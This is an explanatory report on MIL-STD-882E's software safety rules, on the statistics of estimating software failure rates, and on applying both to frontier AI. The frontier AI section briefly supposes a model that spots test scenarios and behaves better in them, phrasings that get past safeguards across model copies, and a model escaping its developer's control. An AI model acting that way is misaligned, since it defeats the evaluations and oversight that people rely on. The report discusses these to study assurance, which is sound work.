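# Level of Rigor Instead of Failure Probability in MIL-STD-882E and Frontier AI Governance

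## How the US military standard rates risk and why it treats software differently

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to find and reduce dangers in equipment before anyone uses it. It applies to weapons, vehicles, infrastructure and the software inside them, from first design to disposal, and a contractor must follow its core sections whenever a defense contract cites it. The department issued the first version in 1969 and the current edition, E, in May 2012. For most equipment, engineers rate a danger by how severe the accident would be and how probable it is. For software, they set probability aside at first and use the severity of the possible accident and the software's degree of control to determine how much analysis and testing it must go through.

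### Reading the risk matrix

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines the basic terms. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, and the accident is called a mishap. A fuel line that runs too close to a hot exhaust pipe is a hazard, and a resulting fire is a mishap. Risk is the combination of the mishap's severity and probability.

Severity has four categories. Category 1, catastrophic, begins at a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million. Category 2, critical, includes permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, and losses from $1 million. Category 3, marginal, starts at one lost work day or $100,000, and anything less is category 4, negligible. The scale has no higher category for harms beyond those normally at stake in a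 weapons program, so ten thousand deaths would get the same rating as one.

Probability has six levels, A to F, and the main text defines them in words: a "frequent" mishap, for example, is one likely to occur often in the life of an item. The only level to which it attaches a number is "improbable", which it generally takes to mean less than one in a million. A fuller set of example numbers stands in Appendix A, which is guidance and binds nobody. Put together, the matrix and the example numbers look like this:

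| Probability level | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent: 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
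| F, eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose the Army is buying 10,000 trucks, and records from an older truck with the same brake valve show that the valve's seal wears through and causes a fatal crash in about 4 of every 10,000 trucks over their service lives. A death makes the severity category 1. Four in 10,000 is 4 × 10⁻⁴, which falls between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, so the probability level is D. The hazard is therefore rated 1D, which is a Serious risk. Before anyone drives the trucks, an official with the right authority must formally accept that risk, and a representative of the users must agree first because the risk is Serious. If the designers improve the valve until the probability drops below one in a million, the hazard moves to 1E, which is still a Medium risk. A potentially fatal hazard never rates Low. It leaves the scale only at level F, which requires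 eliminating the hazard, and the department does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as elimination.

The probability depends on what the engineers divide by. Appendix A lets them count mishaps per item, per flight hour, per missile firing or per mile. If each truck runs 100,000 miles in its life, the same valve causes 4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per mile, and a program that counted by the mile could call the hazard improbable and its risk Medium. The standard therefore requires each program to write down its numerical definitions of probability. Even for hardware, the figure takes some judgment, but it rests on a record of many similar valves wearing out in similar use.

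### Random and systematic failure

The worn seal is an example of random failure, which comes from wear or chance. Engineers can't tell which truck's seal will fail next, but they can work out a failure rate by counting failures across many seals. They can also use such rates in design. If one valve has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given period, two valves that fail independently have a one in a million chance of both failing in that period.

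Now suppose a computer controls the truck's brakes, and its program uses a 32-bit number to count the milliseconds since the computer was switched on. After a little under fifty days, the count reaches its maximum of 4,294,967,295 and returns to zero. If the programmer never allowed for this, and the program releases the brakes when its clock jumps backwards, the truck has a systematic failure, meaning one that stems from a fault in requirements, design or code and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. Every truck running this program will fail if left on for fifty days, though drivers who switch off every night will never see the failure.

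Almost nothing that helped with the seal helps here. A replacement computer has the same fault. A second computer running the same program, switched on at the same moment, fails at the same moment, so adding it does not reduce the probability of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million. Ten years of clean records from 10,000 trucks show only that nobody left a computer running long enough to trigger the fault. Hardware has systematic failures too (a bolt that is too thin on the drawing is too thin on every truck), but it also wears. Code does not wear, so all software failures are systematic.

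Such a failure still has a probability in one sense, because the condition that triggers it occurs with some frequency. But to estimate that probability, engineers would have to know the frequency of conditions they may never have thought of. Showing by testing alone that the probability is very low would take an impractical amount of testing.

### What paragraph 4.4 requires

In paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense writes that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data." Software is generally specific to its application, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability "in the same manner as hardware." The standard therefore requires another approach, which considers the potential severity of the mishap and the degree of control that the software exercises over the hardware.

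Analysts still rate the mishap as a whole in the ordinary matrix, with contributions from hardware, operators and software, and the results of the software analysis feed into that rating. Under paragraph 4.4, the assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely" on severity and probability. This only rules out starting with a failure probability for the software function, as an analyst would for the seal.

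When hardware has no failure data, the department accepts verbal descriptions of probability as "necessary and appropriate". A program could in principle have rated software the same way, by judging a failure to be "remote" and reading the risk level from the matrix. Many safety processes would accept that, but the department tells the program to produce evidence about the software.

The standard gives no data or citations for these reasons, and some are stronger than others. "Difficult at best" supports caution about failure probabilities, but it doesn't show that no such number exists. The point about historical data is strong for newly written code, which has no history. It looks weaker for reused code, and the department's definition of software includes commercial products and items carried over from other programs, some of which have run for years on many machines. But a long record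 is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected, as with the trucks that drivers switched off every night. The department appears to agree, since it advises programs to reassess how much control older software functions have when those functions become part of a larger system of systems.

For software, engineers combine the severity category with a software control category instead of a probability. The control category rates how far the software can cause a mishap with nothing else able to stop it. The resulting index sets the level of rigor, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that the function needs. The grid looks much like the risk matrix, but the department warns readers not to treat it as one. A catastrophic and frequent hazard in the risk matrix counts against the design, whereas a top rating in the software grid only means that the function needs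 the most work before anyone can assess its risk. According to Appendix B, such a rating does not make the design unacceptable.

Paragraph 4.4 is in Section 4 of the standard, one of the two sections a contractor must follow even when the contract names no specific task. A program needs formal approval to use a different grid.

### How the software rules got there

*Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008), a conference briefing by a safety consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, traces how the standard's treatment of risk and software changed over earlier editions. The first, in July 1969, made a system safety program mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought. Edition A, in 1977, added categories of probability to the existing categories of severity and centered the process on accepting risk. Edition B, in 1984, was the first to cover software in detail, and a 1987 notice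 expanded its software tasks. Edition C, in 1993, removed the separate software tasks and had engineers analyze hardware and software together.

Edition D followed in February 2000, under a policy of telling contractors what result the government wanted and letting them choose the method. It contained no task descriptions. According to the foreword of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, a contract that cited the standard without further detail imposed only Section 4.

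Government and industry soon wanted the tasks back. Walker's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) dates the start of the rewrite to 2003. Drafts circulated until 2010, and in 2011 representatives of the military services reviewed the text paragraph by paragraph, making only changes they all agreed on. Reviewers then submitted 522 comments, and two of the recurring complaints concerned the orders of magnitude in the probability levels and the need for clearer software guidance. The May 2012 edition restored the optional task descriptions. It removed the numbers from the main probability table but left them in Appendix A, and it added software to the mandatory part of the standard. This went further than the 2008 plan, in which Smith had listed software techniques among the additions to a guidance appendix.

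According to Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a later briefing by the same consultant, the software method is based on two existing documents: the Pentagon's Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook of August 2010, and AOP-52, a NATO guide of December 2008 to the safety of computing systems in munitions. The control categories keep the handbook's definitions. Smith recommends the method because it follows guidelines that government and industry already recognize and use. That is a fair reason to put it in a standard that contractors must be able to carry out, but it is not evidence that following the guidelines prevents mishaps.

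### The text in force

The current text is edition E with Change 1, which the department issued on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed it as active and the most current version in June 2026.

Change 1 had little to do with software. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that it carried out one action of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. The department added civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that a program must identify. It also tightened the contractual language of paragraph 4.1, reformatted 4.2, and replaced references to one numbered acquisition instruction with references to the whole series. Hales does not list paragraph 4.4 among the changes. Its line on who accepts software risk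 cites that instruction, so the reference there may have changed, but nothing in the list suggests a change to the method. The 2012 wording is therefore still the one to use.

A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the department chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it, or adopt one from outside government. The group found 31 candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation. This was an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010, which the group rejected in December 2022. Hales reports that the evaluators' objections included too little guidance on analyzing hazards from hardware, software and people, the lack of a mandatory risk matrix, and no required approval before exposing people to a hazard. Because federal agencies must use outside standards where practical, the department's standardization council was not satisfied that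 the group had looked hard enough. In March 2023 it sent the group back to question standards bodies and list the gaps in 882E.

That list had 62 entries by October 2024. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, scheduled six meetings to review them. Under their plan, if the working group recommended a revision and the council approved it, the Air Force would prepare an edition F in increments and then plan an edition G. There is no public sign that either has appeared. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules dated 1 May 2026, still cites 882E on high system safety risk. A possible outside alternative, a safety standard for complex defense systems, is also unfinished. The International Electrotechnical Commission briefed the working group on it in April 2023, and the draft, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), is projected to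 be published in April 2027.

The Department of Defense says on its system safety page that it is imperative to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The difficulty of estimating failure probability, described in paragraph 4.4, is greater for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Each new model arrives with little history, and some of the feared mishaps have never happened. Should rules for these systems require a probability estimate, evidence scaled to the severity of what could go wrong, or both, and what would that evidence have to contain?

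## Judging whether a failure probability can be estimated

The phrase "difficult at best" in paragraph 4.4 covers everything from a laborious estimate to a hopeless one. An assessor can tell the two apart by working out how long the software would have to run without failing to support the rate in question, and then asking whether such a run would be good evidence about future use. It is good evidence only if five conditions hold:

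- The assessor knows how people will use the system and tests it on the same mix of inputs.
- The system stays unchanged between the test and the use.
- Each trial is independent of the others.
- The system behaves in a test as it does in use.
- People can survive the failures, notice them and count them.

If the run would take too long, or one of the conditions fails, any number the assessor writes down will be an opinion rather than a measurement.

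### How long the software would have to run

Suppose failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that the software runs for T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). If the true rate were λ or worse, a clean run of T hours would have at most that probability, so a long enough clean run is strong evidence that the rate is lower. To claim this with confidence C, the assessor chooses T so that the probability of a lucky clean run is only 1 − C:

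e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the assessor needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. The best-known target for critical systems is for civil transport aircraft and allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Supporting that rate would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one computer. At 99% confidence, it would take 4.6 billion hours.

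| Highest acceptable failures per hour | Clean hours needed at 95% | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The aviation target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for one critical system would still have about a one in ten chance of that system failing over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

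Testing works for modest targets. For safety software that acts only when called on, the assessor counts those calls, or demands, instead of hours of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say that 3,000 demands without failure support a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and that 4,600 support it at 99%. One in 1,000 was the requirement for the main software-based shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. At ten minutes per simulated emergency, 3,000 demands would take about three weeks of continuous testing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think random testing can give credible evidence down to about one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence.

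### Why finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the standard demonstration that testing cannot show that a system meets the strict targets. It calculates how long testers would wait, on average, to see the first failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

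Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. In earlier experiments, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they found that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes if it handled ten inputs a second. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

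The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and fixing each one improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from a military command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

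Their best-known result concerns software that has not failed at all. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So software that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure, and a smaller chance of lasting longer. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must believe in those odds before the test begins.

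A good track record for the development method gives only limited assurance about the next system. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the next system is never exactly like the earlier ones and few methods have any record of successes at this level of reliability.

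### What a clean record has to look like

Some engineers reject the whole calculation for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that it assumes the same chance of failure on every run. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. By the formula above, that record supports a failure rate below about 9 in 100,000 per hour, but the program would have failed the next day.

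Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software failures are systematic, but nobody knows when the triggering input will arrive, and they treat this uncertainty as a probability. The leap-year case doesn't refute them, because the test period contained no 29 February and later use did, so the mix of inputs differed. Daniels and Tudor are more persuasive about how hard it is to notice such differences. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show whether the software can run for two hours. This undercuts the last column of the table, because a thousand of the truck computers from the previous section, run for thirty hours each, would never come near the fiftieth day.

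Ladkin and Littlewood require the future mix of inputs to be exactly the same as the past mix. Some critical software has a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The operating records usually omit that mode. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input mixes match in every other respect. In another case, a developer was sure that its software did not depend on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

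Every failure must also be detected, including any that another fault hides, and the software must not change. According to Daniels and Tudor, running a program for 10,000 hours without failure is quite different from running it for 10,000 hours, seeing ten failures and fixing the ten faults. Hours run on the old version don't count toward the new one unless somebody can show why the change doesn't matter.

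Some software meets these demands. Ladkin and Littlewood's example is a nuclear protection function that starts from the same state each time, reads its sensors for a short period, either acts or doesn't, and resets. Each activation is then a separate trial, like a coin toss. They also count a longer sequence of inputs as one trial if the software returns to its starting state at the end.

### Why extra versions do not rescue the estimate

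Identical copies of a program fail together, so engineers hoped to get the benefit of redundant valves through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions from one specification and the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, execute once a second, and decide by majority. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻², a million times higher.

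Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students did not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 got more than 99.9% of the cases right.

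Given their individual failure rates, two or more versions would have been expected to fail together in about 126 of the million cases if they had failed independently. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 rejects independence at 99% confidence.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the two comparisons disagree. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

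Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by agents in three programming languages. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently, and traced many of them to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

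Extra versions often make software more reliable, but the assessor can't calculate by how much. The assessor has to measure the joint failure rate, and if it is very low, this takes as much testing as measuring an equally low rate for a single version. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

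### Starting from a belief

Because testing alone is limited, the main replies add other evidence, such as careful analysis of the code or the record of similar systems. Using Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express this evidence as a prior probability and then update it with the test results.

An assessor can get a desired answer by choosing a prior that favors it. Conservative Bayesian methods limit this by requiring only part of the prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that have strong support, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst result (Salako and Muhammad, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

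Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that some software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000 and states no other belief about its failure rate. If the software then handles 10,000 demands without failing, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a probability of at least 88% that it will handle the next 10,000. An observer with no opinion would have said 50%. Most of the difference comes from the assessor's belief, which already guaranteed 81% before any testing. The tests added seven points, so the result is only as good as the reasons for being 90% sure. The method also assumes independent trials unless the assessor builds in a more general model, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

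Littlewood and Rushby instead estimate the chance that software has no critical faults. Such software never fails, however long it runs. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program is fault-free, its chance of surviving any period, even a billion hours, is at least 90%. Failure-free operation could not support that conclusion by itself, however long it lasted.

They apply the idea to a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to safety. Channel A is complicated and fails on a fraction pA of demands. Channel B is so simple that it might be perfect, and pB is the probability that it is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, which has a probability of at most pA × pB. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection is a fixed fact about B and does not depend on which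 demand arrives. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complicated channels would run into Knight and Leveson's problem.

Assessors may have doubts that affect both channels, such as whether the safety requirements are correct. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for these doubts and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. With Sizewell's one in 1,000 for channel A, and an assumed one in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 in 100,000. Testing alone would need about 150,000 demands without a failure to support that bound.

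The approach depends on B being simple enough for people to analyze thoroughly, and on a defensible value for pB. A single fault found in testing ends the claim that B is perfect, and the developers must then replace the whole channel. It is also an open question whether following a standard gives good grounds for believing that software is fault-free. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to validate the theory that following a standard justifies confidence in fault-freeness, which in turn supports a cautious prediction of failure-free running. He noted that nobody can evaluate such standards by counting failures, because software of the required quality should show none.

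### Frontier AI against the same conditions

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared the best image classifiers of the time with safety integrity levels, the bands of tolerable failure rate used in industrial safety standards. The classifiers mislabeled more than one image in 100, which put them in the lowest band at best. A classifier handling ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest numerical level for aviation. Lohn concluded that AI faced a reliability problem rather than a testing problem.

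His figures are now out of date. He could make the comparison because each system had a single narrow task. Anyone can count a classifier's mistakes on a fixed set of images with known right answers, but a general-purpose model's mistakes are often hard to count.

Frontier AI models accumulate running time quickly. If 100 million people used a model for an hour a day, it would run for 3 billion hours in a month, enough to show that it met the aviation target if there were no failures. Developers can therefore measure the rates of many ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to medical questions, quite precisely. But most of those hours come after release, when the public is exposed to any failures.

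It is hard to know in advance how a general-purpose model will be used, because users decide what it is for. A set of test questions is the developer's guess about what they will ask. Deliberate misuse makes a failure probability even harder to estimate, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail instead of drawing them at random. A failure probability for the average user is therefore little help in predicting how often an attacker will succeed.

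Frontier systems also change quickly. The 23 models in Ron and colleagues' experiment included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 variants from OpenAI and two successive versions each of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. Under Daniels and Tudor's rule, the record starts over with each new version and with each change to the instructions, filters and tools around a model. A developer would need a measure of similarity to argue that the old record carries over to a new version, and Littlewood and Strigini found that none existed even for ordinary software.

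Whether conversations are independent trials depends on the system and the kind of failure. A conversation that begins from a blank state could count as one trial under Ladkin and Littlewood's rule for long input sequences. But an agent that keeps notes between sessions or works with other agents is affected by what happened earlier. All copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so a phrasing that gets past one copy's safeguards will tend to work on the others. For that kind of failure, a million conversations amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

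A second AI model that watches the first doesn't restore independence, because Ron and colleagues found different models failing on the same inputs. A large model is also too complex to be Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel. A physical limit on what the system can do, or a short program that blocks a fixed list of actions, might be simple enough.

Estimating a failure probability from tests requires that the system behave the same in tests as in use. This is rarely a concern for a reactor shutdown program, which has no means of responding to the difference. A language model, however, takes in the whole test scenario as text, including any detail that marks it as a test. If the model recognizes such details and behaves better as a result, a test record without failures describes only its behavior in tests. More testing of the same kind would not help, because the difference between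 test and use would remain. The assessor would need separate evidence that the model can't tell tests from use, or that it behaves the same when it can.

The last condition matters most for the worst hazards. The probability for the truck's brake valve came from a record of crashes. Those crashes were terrible for the people in them, but others could still count them and fix the valve. There is no such record of a frontier model helping someone kill thousands of people or escaping its developer's control, and the first such event might be one from which nobody can recover. That rules out failing, fixing the problem and measuring the improvement.

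Years without such a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If society would tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher would take about 30,000 disaster-free years, even if every other condition held. Ten disaster-free years support only a rate below about 0.3 a year, or roughly one disaster every three years. Some failures could also go unnoticed for a long time, as when a model gives real help to an attacker who has not yet acted.

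Whether a failure probability can be estimated therefore depends more on the hazard than on the system. For the same model, an assessor might be able to measure the rate of bad medical advice but not the probability of a catastrophe.

### Putting a number on an argument

When nobody can count failures, an assessor can still judge how confident to be in the argument that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an example safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The example argues that a model would not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The paper works through one small part of it, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

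That piece has seven parts. Three are claims that rest directly on evidence, three are the reasons for thinking that the evidence supports those claims, and the last is the reason for thinking that the three claims together are enough. All seven must be true. If they are independent and each has the same probability p, then 95% confidence in the whole requires

p × p × p × p × p × p × p = p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

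For the whole argument to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven parts needs about 99.3%. If each had 95%, the whole would have only 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The researchers tried example values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims that rest on evidence, allowed for some doubt about the reasoning, and got about 20% for the whole.

The requirement is about as strict without the independence assumption. Barrett and colleagues also added up the doubts about each part, which gives a safe lower limit on overall confidence even when the parts depend on one another. Splitting a total doubt of 5% across seven parts leaves about 0.7% for each, so each part again needs about 99.3% confidence. A full safety case has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could do better with several separate arguments for the same claim, so that one could fail without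 undermining the others. The benefit could be lost if the arguments shared a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

The 95% here is confidence that the argument is right, not the probability of a mishap. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. But a forecaster can check past forecasts against the weather, and frontier AI safety cases have no comparable record. To estimate the inputs, the researchers tested a procedure in which language models act as a panel of experts and revise their estimates in rounds. They recommend it partly because other people can reproduce the results, which helps outside reviewers but doesn't ensure that the estimates are correct.

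They also ran into a difficulty that better estimates would not remove. The method they followed requires an assessment of the risk from any remaining doubt, including its severity and likelihood. One such doubt was whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time, and nobody can assess the likelihood of an attack that nobody has thought of. For such cases, they suggest putting more weight on resilience and arguing that society could withstand the attack if it came.

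## Assigning a level of rigor to a software function

The method in paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E does not use a failure probability for the software. Engineers first list the system's functions and identify those that can contribute to a mishap. For each of these, they rate the severity of the mishap and then how much control the software has. They look up the two ratings in a matrix to get an index, then do the analysis and testing that the index requires.

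The standard describes that analysis and testing in a few lines. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard also does little to define specific measures for reducing each level of risk. Engineers can find more detail in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, a body of the US military services. The guide breaks the standard down into tasks that a program can write into a contract.

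An unmanned vehicle might carry supplies around a military depot where people also walk. It weighs half a ton and travels at 5 meters per second, about 11 miles an hour. An onboard program uses a camera and a heat sensor to detect people and applies the brakes when someone is in the way. How much analysis and testing does that program need?

### Finding the functions that matter

The first step is a functional hazard analysis, which is optional in the standard but a prerequisite for every level of rigor in the joint-services guide. Analysts list the functions described in the system's documents, then the functions they think the system can perform, and reconcile the two lists. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend also examining the physical components, because parts, especially off-the-shelf ones, may have functions missing from the system's documents.

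For the vehicle, the documents might list following a route, stopping for people, releasing the brakes, reporting its position and recording video. The manual for the drive unit might add a maintenance mode that lets technicians move the vehicle with person detection switched off. Such a mode belongs on the list because operating records may omit it, as they usually did with Ladkin and Littlewood's hidden maintenance mode.

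Analysts then ask what would happen if each function failed in any of four ways:

- **It does not happen at all.** Someone steps out and the vehicle keeps going.
- **It happens wrongly.** The vehicle brakes too gently, or brakes for a shadow.
- **It happens out of sequence.** The program releases the brakes before checking that the person has moved.
- **It happens at the wrong time.** Braking half a second late costs 2.5 meters.

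A function that could lead to a mishap in any of these ways is safety-significant, and analysts trace it to the parts of the program that carry it out. Analysts can easily overlook functions without a safety purpose, such as releasing the brakes, even though releasing them at the wrong moment is as dangerous as failing to stop.

In Smith's outline of the procedure, engineers start from a hazard they have already identified and ask how much control the software has over it. Starting from the software's functions instead can turn up a hazard that nobody has listed. Under the guide, programs are expected to do both analyses at about the same time, so that each corrects the other.

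### Rating the severity

The function's severity category is based on its worst consequence, not counting safeguards. A half-ton vehicle that hits a person at 5 meters per second could kill them, so the stopping function is in severity category 1, catastrophic.

The severity rating depends on the worst credible outcome, so a lower rating isn't justified even if most people would escape with broken bones. The backup brake doesn't justify one either, because it makes a collision less likely but does nothing for a person the vehicle hits. According to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, severity usually stays the same throughout development unless the design or the system's capabilities change. Replacing the vehicle with a 10-kilogram one might justify a lower category, but adding sensors would not.

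### Rating how much control the software has

MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories. In plain words, they are:

| Category | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | The software controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing else has a planned, safe way to detect a problem and step in before the mishap. |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and step in. Software also belongs here if it displays information on which an operator must act immediately, in a set way, to prevent a mishap. |
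| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | The software issues commands that something else must complete, and the system has redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition. Software also belongs here if it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions and the system has several such safeguards. |
| 4 | Influential | The software supplies safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap. |
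| 5 | No safety impact | The software does not control safety-significant hardware and does not produce or carry safety-significant information. |

The main definitions of categories 1 and 2 depend on whether anything else can step in, so "autonomous" here does not refer to intelligence. Ten lines of code that fire an airbag would be in category 1 if nothing could stop them from firing it at the wrong time. The notes to both categories also mention complexity, such as parallel processors and many interfaces.

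The definitions use the term "control entity" for whatever steps in. Under the guide's glossary, this can be a person, another program or the logic in a chip. A program can therefore have its control rating lowered because a second program can step in, and the second program then needs its own rating.

### Reading the index from the matrix

Engineers find the software criticality index where the severity column meets the control row. Index 1 is the most critical.

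| Control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index depends on both severity and control. A function linked to a possible death can have an index of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much control the software has, or 5 if the software has no part in safety. Software that acts without any safeguard gets index 1 if it could maim someone and index 4 if it could only bruise them.

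The first two rows differ only in the critical column. For a hazard that could kill, the index stays at 1 even with a single independent backup. The Department of Defense gives no reason, though it may have thought one backup was not enough protection against a death.

### Adding stops to the vehicle

**The software works alone.** Once the brakes are on, the vehicle needs 5 meters to stop. The program takes 0.2 seconds to react, during which the vehicle travels another meter, so it can stop within 6 meters. A remote operator also watches by video and has a stop button, but if the video delay and the operator's reaction together take two seconds, the vehicle covers 10 meters before it starts to brake. If someone steps out 10 meters ahead and the program misses them, the vehicle reaches them just as the operator's command takes effect. The control category is therefore 1 rather than 2, because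 the operator has no time to step in, and the index is 1.

The designers add a laser scanner with its own connection to the brakes. The scanner applies the brakes when anything comes within 7 meters, which leaves enough room to stop if the program misses a person. The control category is now 2, but the index stays at 1.

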